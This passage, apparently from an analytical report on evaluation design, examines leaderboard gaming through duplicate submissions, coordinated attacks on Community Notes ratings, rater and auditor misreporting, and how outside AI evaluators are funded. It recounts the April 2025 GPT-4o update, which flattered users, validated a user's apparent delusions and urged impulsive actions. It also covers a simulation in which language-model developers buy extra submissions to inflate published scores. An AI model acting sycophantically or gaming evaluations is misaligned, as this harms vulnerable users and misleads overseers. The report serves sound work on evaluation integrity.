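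Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains by submitting another copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them submits five copies instead, that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations based on the leaderboard of 1 January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding. These simulations treat the published scores as the models' true quality and assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

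The proposed solution, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models. The platform then lowers a model's score if necessary so that it doesn't exceed the score of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1395 and B scores 1410, the platform lowers B to 1395. If A scores 1410 and B scores 1395, both scores stand. B can never outscore A, so submitting B gains almost nothing. The small remaining gain comes from B's effect on the other models' scores, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

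The method is approximately strategyproof against copying, but it gives some developers a new reason to rank their own models dishonestly. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one may care most about coming first on the open-weight list. If it ranks the two honestly, a closed-model score that is low by chance could lower the open-weight model's score too. Hays and colleagues propose one version that ignores the developer's ranking wherever the votes clearly separate the models, and another that corrects scores separately within each list.

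### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The ratings determine whether X shows a note to the public, so this is a release rule in all but name. To prevent one political side from controlling the outcome, the algorithm models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

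The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. If a note gets good ratings from both sides, the last term can't explain them, so the algorithm gives the note a high helpfulness estimate. X publishes a note only if this estimate is above 0.4 and the note's slant is below 0.5 in either direction. The algorithm also excludes raters who match its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time.

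In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of the helpful notes under favourable conditions, and more when raters varied widely in leniency. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Sparse ratings are therefore probably a large part of the problem, although the notes also varied less in that test.

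Truong and colleagues then made some raters mark helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The filter had worked well when fewer raters were dishonest, but at this level they shifted the consensus it used to identify them.

Attackers who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up about 20% of the rater pool to suppress all of them. The other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes, attackers making up as little as 5% of the pool could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

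In the data that Truong and colleagues used to design the simulation, 5% to 20% of raters would be about 58,000 to 231,000 people. A real attack could need more people, because the simulated attackers knew exactly how helpful each note was, which real ones don't. It could also need fewer, because the simulation assigned attackers to notes without regard to their targets, whereas a real group could concentrate on the notes it wanted to suppress. Truong and colleagues mention reports of politically motivated ratings on the platform, but their own results come entirely from simulated raters. They tested only attempts to block notes, so the results don't show how many people it would take to get a bad note published.

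### Giving more weight to informative raters

After adjusting for raters' leniency and political leaning, the standard Community Notes algorithm gives every rater the same influence on a note's estimated helpfulness. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives each rater a weight, ρ, and multiplies the note's helpfulness by ρ in the formula. Raters whose scores closely follow the estimated helpfulness of notes get a higher weight. As in the Dawid–Skene model, the algorithm estimates the weights from the ratings alone.

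Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. Most raters' weights stayed close to 1, but the bottom 1% had weights of 0.48 or less. The new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, measured by how closely each method's early estimates matched its own later ones. This shows that the new method settles faster, but not that its estimates are correct. In a separate test on simulated ratings with known answers, the new method was more accurate than the standard algorithm, and its advantage grew with the share of bad raters.

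Goyal and colleagues tested coordinated attacks by adding hostile ratings to the real data. Each of 100 groups gave the lowest rating to popular notes from the other side. The study reports the reduction in the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores. The square root of the average squared change is the typical change, in standard deviations of note quality.

| Attackers per group | Typical change, standard algorithm | Typical change, new method | Reduction in typical change | Reduction in squared change |
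|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% | 28.9% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% | 38.8% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% | 31.4% |

The method helps, but attackers can still move scores substantially. It was much better at recognising bad raters who weren't coordinating than those who were. When Goyal and colleagues made 1,000 to 100,000 raters vote along political lines, at random, or always in favour, the method gave a randomly chosen bad rater a lower weight than a randomly chosen honest one about 96% of the time, but the bad raters still kept roughly half or more of their influence.

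Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly for months to build up a high weight and then use it against a few notes. A large enough group could also shift the consensus that determines the weights. Even without an attack, consensus-based weighting could give experts in a mixed pool too little influence, as Dawid–Skene can when crowd workers make the same mistakes.

### Open and closed pools

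In an open pool of people rating AI systems, as on Community Notes, anyone can join, including people with a stake in the result, and one person may control several accounts. Community Notes volunteers can also choose which notes to rate, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented on the notes they care about most. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose their prompts but not the models.

A developer with a closed, paid pool knows who the raters are and decides which answers each of them sees. The developer can include answers of known quality and dismiss raters who misjudge them. But paid raters may have a stake in the release decision too, and each of them has a lot of influence in a small pool. Much of Chatbot Arena's appeal is that developers can learn from it how the public will use a system, and they learn less about this from a closed pool.

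In the invented closed pool of ten, one expert who rejects everything is enough to stop the release. In an open pool of 1,000 raters with the same mix and equal workloads, it would take 48 raters, drawn evenly from both groups. One person could control all 48 accounts if the developer doesn't check identities. In the closed pool, the developer knows who the expert is and can ask another expert to rate the same answers.

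## What happened when ratings had consequences

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on the strength of users' reactions and withdrew it within days.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates at the time. It ran each new model on stored questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced model designers on its staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product.

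The model generally did well on the stored questions, and it also did well in the A/B test. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the good results against the unease of a few testers, and it decided to launch the model.

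The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reported examples, including one in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

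The users and testers disagreed, but they were judging different things. Users rated whether they liked the model's responses, while testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. As in the comparisons of crowd workers and experts, both groups could be right about their own question.

The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy, because user ratings had helped to cause it. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users could therefore reward the same flattering answers in both training and the test, so the two results may not have been independent evidence.

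Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, also credit users with exposing the sycophancy by complaining on social media. They say this worked because the sycophancy affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Complaints about a fault that harmed only a small group might never have spread. The paper proposes a permanent system in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an administrator looks for patterns.

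Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone rated strategically. The testers were employees and may have wanted a launch, but the doubts they reported were reasons not to launch. The evidence is limited because OpenAI wrote the account and didn't publish individual ratings. Some testers could have kept stronger doubts to themselves. If the wish to launch influenced anything, it may have been how the company weighed the ratings rather than the ratings themselves.

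Hindsight probably makes the testers' doubts look more reliable than they were. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but it doesn't say in its account how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Then about one in six of the updates that made them uneasy would have a serious fault. Their unease would be a weak reason to cancel a launch, though it would still justify spending another week finding out what bothers them.

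OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. The first change gives testers something closer to a veto, though OpenAI didn't specify how strong or widely shared their doubts must be to block a launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

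### Ratings for pay or promotion

The GPT-4o case can't show how often raters misreport to influence a release. An ordinary evaluation can't show it either, because the developer receives only the submitted rating, not the rater's private opinion. Researchers in other fields have found ways around this, for example by comparing ratings that have consequences with ratings that don't.

In *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (1997), I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams combined 22 studies of performance ratings at work, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings that would affect decisions such as pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or to help employees improve. The difference was larger in real workplaces than in laboratories, and larger when practising managers rated their actual subordinates than when students rated people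 they had only read about or seen on video.

An increase of that size could easily change a release decision. Suppose each expert in the invented example privately scores every answer, the scores follow a bell curve, and the expert accepts any answer that scores above a fixed cut-off. Adding a third of a standard deviation to every score would raise the experts' acceptance rate from 69.5% to about 80%, so the model would be released even if every rater were an expert.

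Managers may have given the higher ratings honestly. A manager who knows that a low rating will prevent someone from getting a raise may look harder for reasons to be generous. We also can't tell from the gap which set of ratings was more accurate.

A developer could still rank systems correctly if every rater became more generous by the same amount, but consequences can also make ratings less informative. Gary Greguras, Chet Robie and colleagues studied ratings of managers by their peers and subordinates in *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose on the Quality of Multisource Ratings* (2003). When subordinates' ratings fed into personnel decisions, real differences between managers accounted for less of the variance than when the ratings were used only for development. In AI rating terms, the consequences lowered the ICC. For peers, the purpose made no significant difference.

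People who rate AI systems may also know that their ratings have consequences, but most have no relationship with the people whose system they are rating. A crowd worker never meets the developers, and so is more like the students who rated strangers, while an in-house expert may know the team whose launch is at stake. In a mixed pool, the experts could therefore become more generous when the stakes rise while the crowd workers barely change. A developer might mistake this difference for an effect of expertise.

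A developer could measure the effect fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign raters to two groups, use one group's ratings for the release decision and the other's only for research, and truthfully tell each group how its ratings would be used. If every rating were independent, about 300 ratings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 80%. In practice, the developer would need more ratings, and many raters in each group, because raters already differ in strictness.

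### Exam scores near the pass mark

Misreporting can also show up as a cluster of ratings around a known threshold. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff looked for this pattern in New York's Regents exams, which high school students need to pass to graduate. Until the early 2010s, teachers marked the exams at their own schools. A score of 65 was the main pass mark, and 55 could count towards a less demanding diploma.

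Honest scores should form a smooth curve, with about as many students at 64 as at 65. In the New York City data, too few students had scores just below the pass marks and too many had scores at or just above them. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks.

Teachers seem to have manipulated scores to spare students the consequences of failing, rather than to help their schools, which the city judged partly on results. Dee and colleagues found similar manipulation where schools had weaker incentives to raise scores, or none. The teachers misreported scores to change students' outcomes and gained nothing themselves, so removing bonuses or checking for financial conflicts of interest wouldn't have prevented it.

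A rule intended to make marking more accurate gave teachers the opportunity to manipulate scores. Schools had to re-mark some papers that fell just short of passing, but not papers that had just passed. Manipulation dropped by about 80% after the state ended this practice in 2011. The rest disappeared when the city stopped letting schools mark their own students' exams.

Re-checking only the failures would bias a release decision even with honest raters. If the invented pool's long-run acceptance rate for a model is 70%, ordering a second batch of 100 ratings whenever the model fails the first raises its chance of passing from about 16% to about 30%. The developer should set the number of ratings beforehand, or re-check passes as often as failures.

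Manipulating a release score is harder in one respect. A teacher could see a student's total and knew exactly how many points were missing, whereas a person rating an AI system usually sees only their own ratings, not the pool's average. Hiding interim scores and the threshold from raters preserves this protection. But the pattern that exposed the teachers, too many scores just above the passing mark, would also be hard to find. Dee and colleagues had a great many exam scores, while a developer makes only a few release decisions a year. A developer that tests dozens of versions could at least check whether suspiciously many barely pass.

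Knowing that manipulation is common doesn't restore the lost information. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models an online platform that rewards sellers for a top rating, where sellers can pay to inflate their ratings and buyers know this. Once the reward is large enough, increasing it further makes the ratings less useful for every decision a buyer might face, because more sellers display the same top score.

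A version with only two ratings shows why. Suppose 60 of 100 systems would pass an honest evaluation, and 54 of those are fit for release. The other 40 would fail, and 10 of those are fit. If half of the fit systems and half of the unfit systems in the failing group get a pass anyway, 80 systems pass and 59 of them are fit. A well-informed buyer can lower their confidence that a passing system is fit from 90% to 74%, but can't tell which 20 systems should have failed. Nguyen assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating inflate at the same rate. The result may not hold if bad sellers find inflation easier or harder than good ones do.

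### Auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, and randomly assigned about half to the new system.

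Plants in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings clustered just below the legal limit, much like the exam scores in New York. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst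 polluters.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. For example, central payment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements. A developer who copies only one part of the arrangement can't count on the same result.

Of the studies from other fields, this is the strongest evidence for designers of AI evaluations, because random assignment shows that the incentives changed the auditors' reports. An outside evaluator whom a developer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. The largest difference is that a second team of engineers could measure the smoke from a chimney and get roughly the same number as an honest auditor. Two honest experts may disagree about an AI system's answer, so a failed re-check isn't proof of misconduct.

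Re-checks still help if the developer looks at the direction of the disagreements. In the invented example, two honest experts who rate the same 100 answers disagree on about 12, and each is the more lenient one in about six of those. If one expert wants a launch and falsely accepts nine more answers, the number of disagreements rises only to about 17, which could happen by chance. But that expert is now the more lenient one in about 13 cases and the stricter one in about four. AI outputs are also easier to re-check than pollution because a developer can save an answer and show the same text to a second rater months later.

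### Who chooses and pays outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, syndicated from Reuters, notes that both companies choose their own reviewers. The evaluators don't decide whether a system is released, but their findings may influence that decision and will affect how the public sees the company.

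Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company will invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic therefore both chose its evaluator and pays it, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

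Accenture has a reputation to protect, which should discourage it from hiding serious problems. But it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators who have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. A flat fee would meet the condition on pay, but an evaluator could still worry about whether the developer will renew the contract.

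METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Straits Times reported that it would use its own funds for its work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. The update lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to NDTV, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR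 can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish anything. The nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, though it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of another. Requiring approval can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest, because readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell how many unfavourable ones the developer held back.

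| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | the plant | the plant |
| Gujarat, new system | random assignment | a central pool |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR |

METR's funding removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but the developer still decides whether to invite METR. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason not to offend the company. METR's right to publish its assessments and dispute redactions makes that pressure easier for outsiders to notice.

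American lawmakers have so far focused on who may act as an evaluator. The table draws on a survey of legislation up to October 2026 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Who approves evaluators | Must developers have an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | the state's Government Operations Agency | no |
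| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | the Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five in a pilot | no |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | not specified | large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | the Department of Commerce | very large frontier developers, every six months |

A government licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed one. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. The effect of that rule depends largely on whether it bars auditors from taking a fee from the company they audit or only from owning shares in it. The survey lists no measure that assigns evaluators to companies at random or pays them from a common fund.

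Connecticut's pilot also rewards companies that pass by letting them use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If companies can choose among the approved evaluators, the evaluators could end up competing to pass them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could take its business to another.

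Their own proposal resembles the new system in Gujarat. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an administrator independent of both sides would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would decide who qualifies and inspect a selection of evaluations, some chosen at random. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block.

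There are precedents for different parts of such a fund. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees. It is a good model for re-checking, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The Food and Drug Administration is a closer match on selection, because drug companies pay fees that fund its reviews but can't choose another reviewer.

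Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for AI than randomly assigning auditors was in Gujarat. Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. An expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on cyberattacks. Many evaluators also share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the people they evaluate, no matter who pays them. Until the pool grows, it may be more practical to have a second evaluator, whom the developer didn't choose, repeat part of each assessment.

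### A simulation of evaluator capture

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator comes to depend on money from the companies it evaluates and its results become less useful to everyone else. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates one form of it in a market with six AI developers, 51 customer groups, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Each run covered 40 rounds, each representing a month. The developers, regulator and funders followed fixed rules in one version, while language models made their strategic decisions in the other.

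In the capture condition, the evaluator charged for each submission and published a developer's best result, much like private testing on Chatbot Arena. The language models could submit up to ten times per round. Paying developers also got early information about how new tests would be scored, and some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

The two versions gave opposite results for capture's effect on competition, and neither is reliable enough to conclude that capture helps or harms it. Dave and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.17 for six equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. Capture raised the index by an average of 0.041 across 30 rule-based runs, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20). In the only two runs with language models, the index fell by 0.019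 and 0.039.

In both language-model runs, capture slightly widened the gap between a developer's published scores and how well it satisfied its customers, by 0.011 and 0.008. The model's design makes a wider gap likely, because publishing the best of several submissions inflates the scores but not the simulated customers' satisfaction. Average spending on safety also fell slightly in both runs. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while giving less of its budget to safety. Dave and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for others to test rather than as predictions.

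The simulated evaluator sells extra attempts and early information, but it never falsifies a score. The auditors in Gujarat did falsify results, so the simulation leaves out the behaviour with the best field evidence. To study it, Dave and colleagues would have to let the evaluator falsify scores to keep a customer, and give the regulator a way to repeat the tests.
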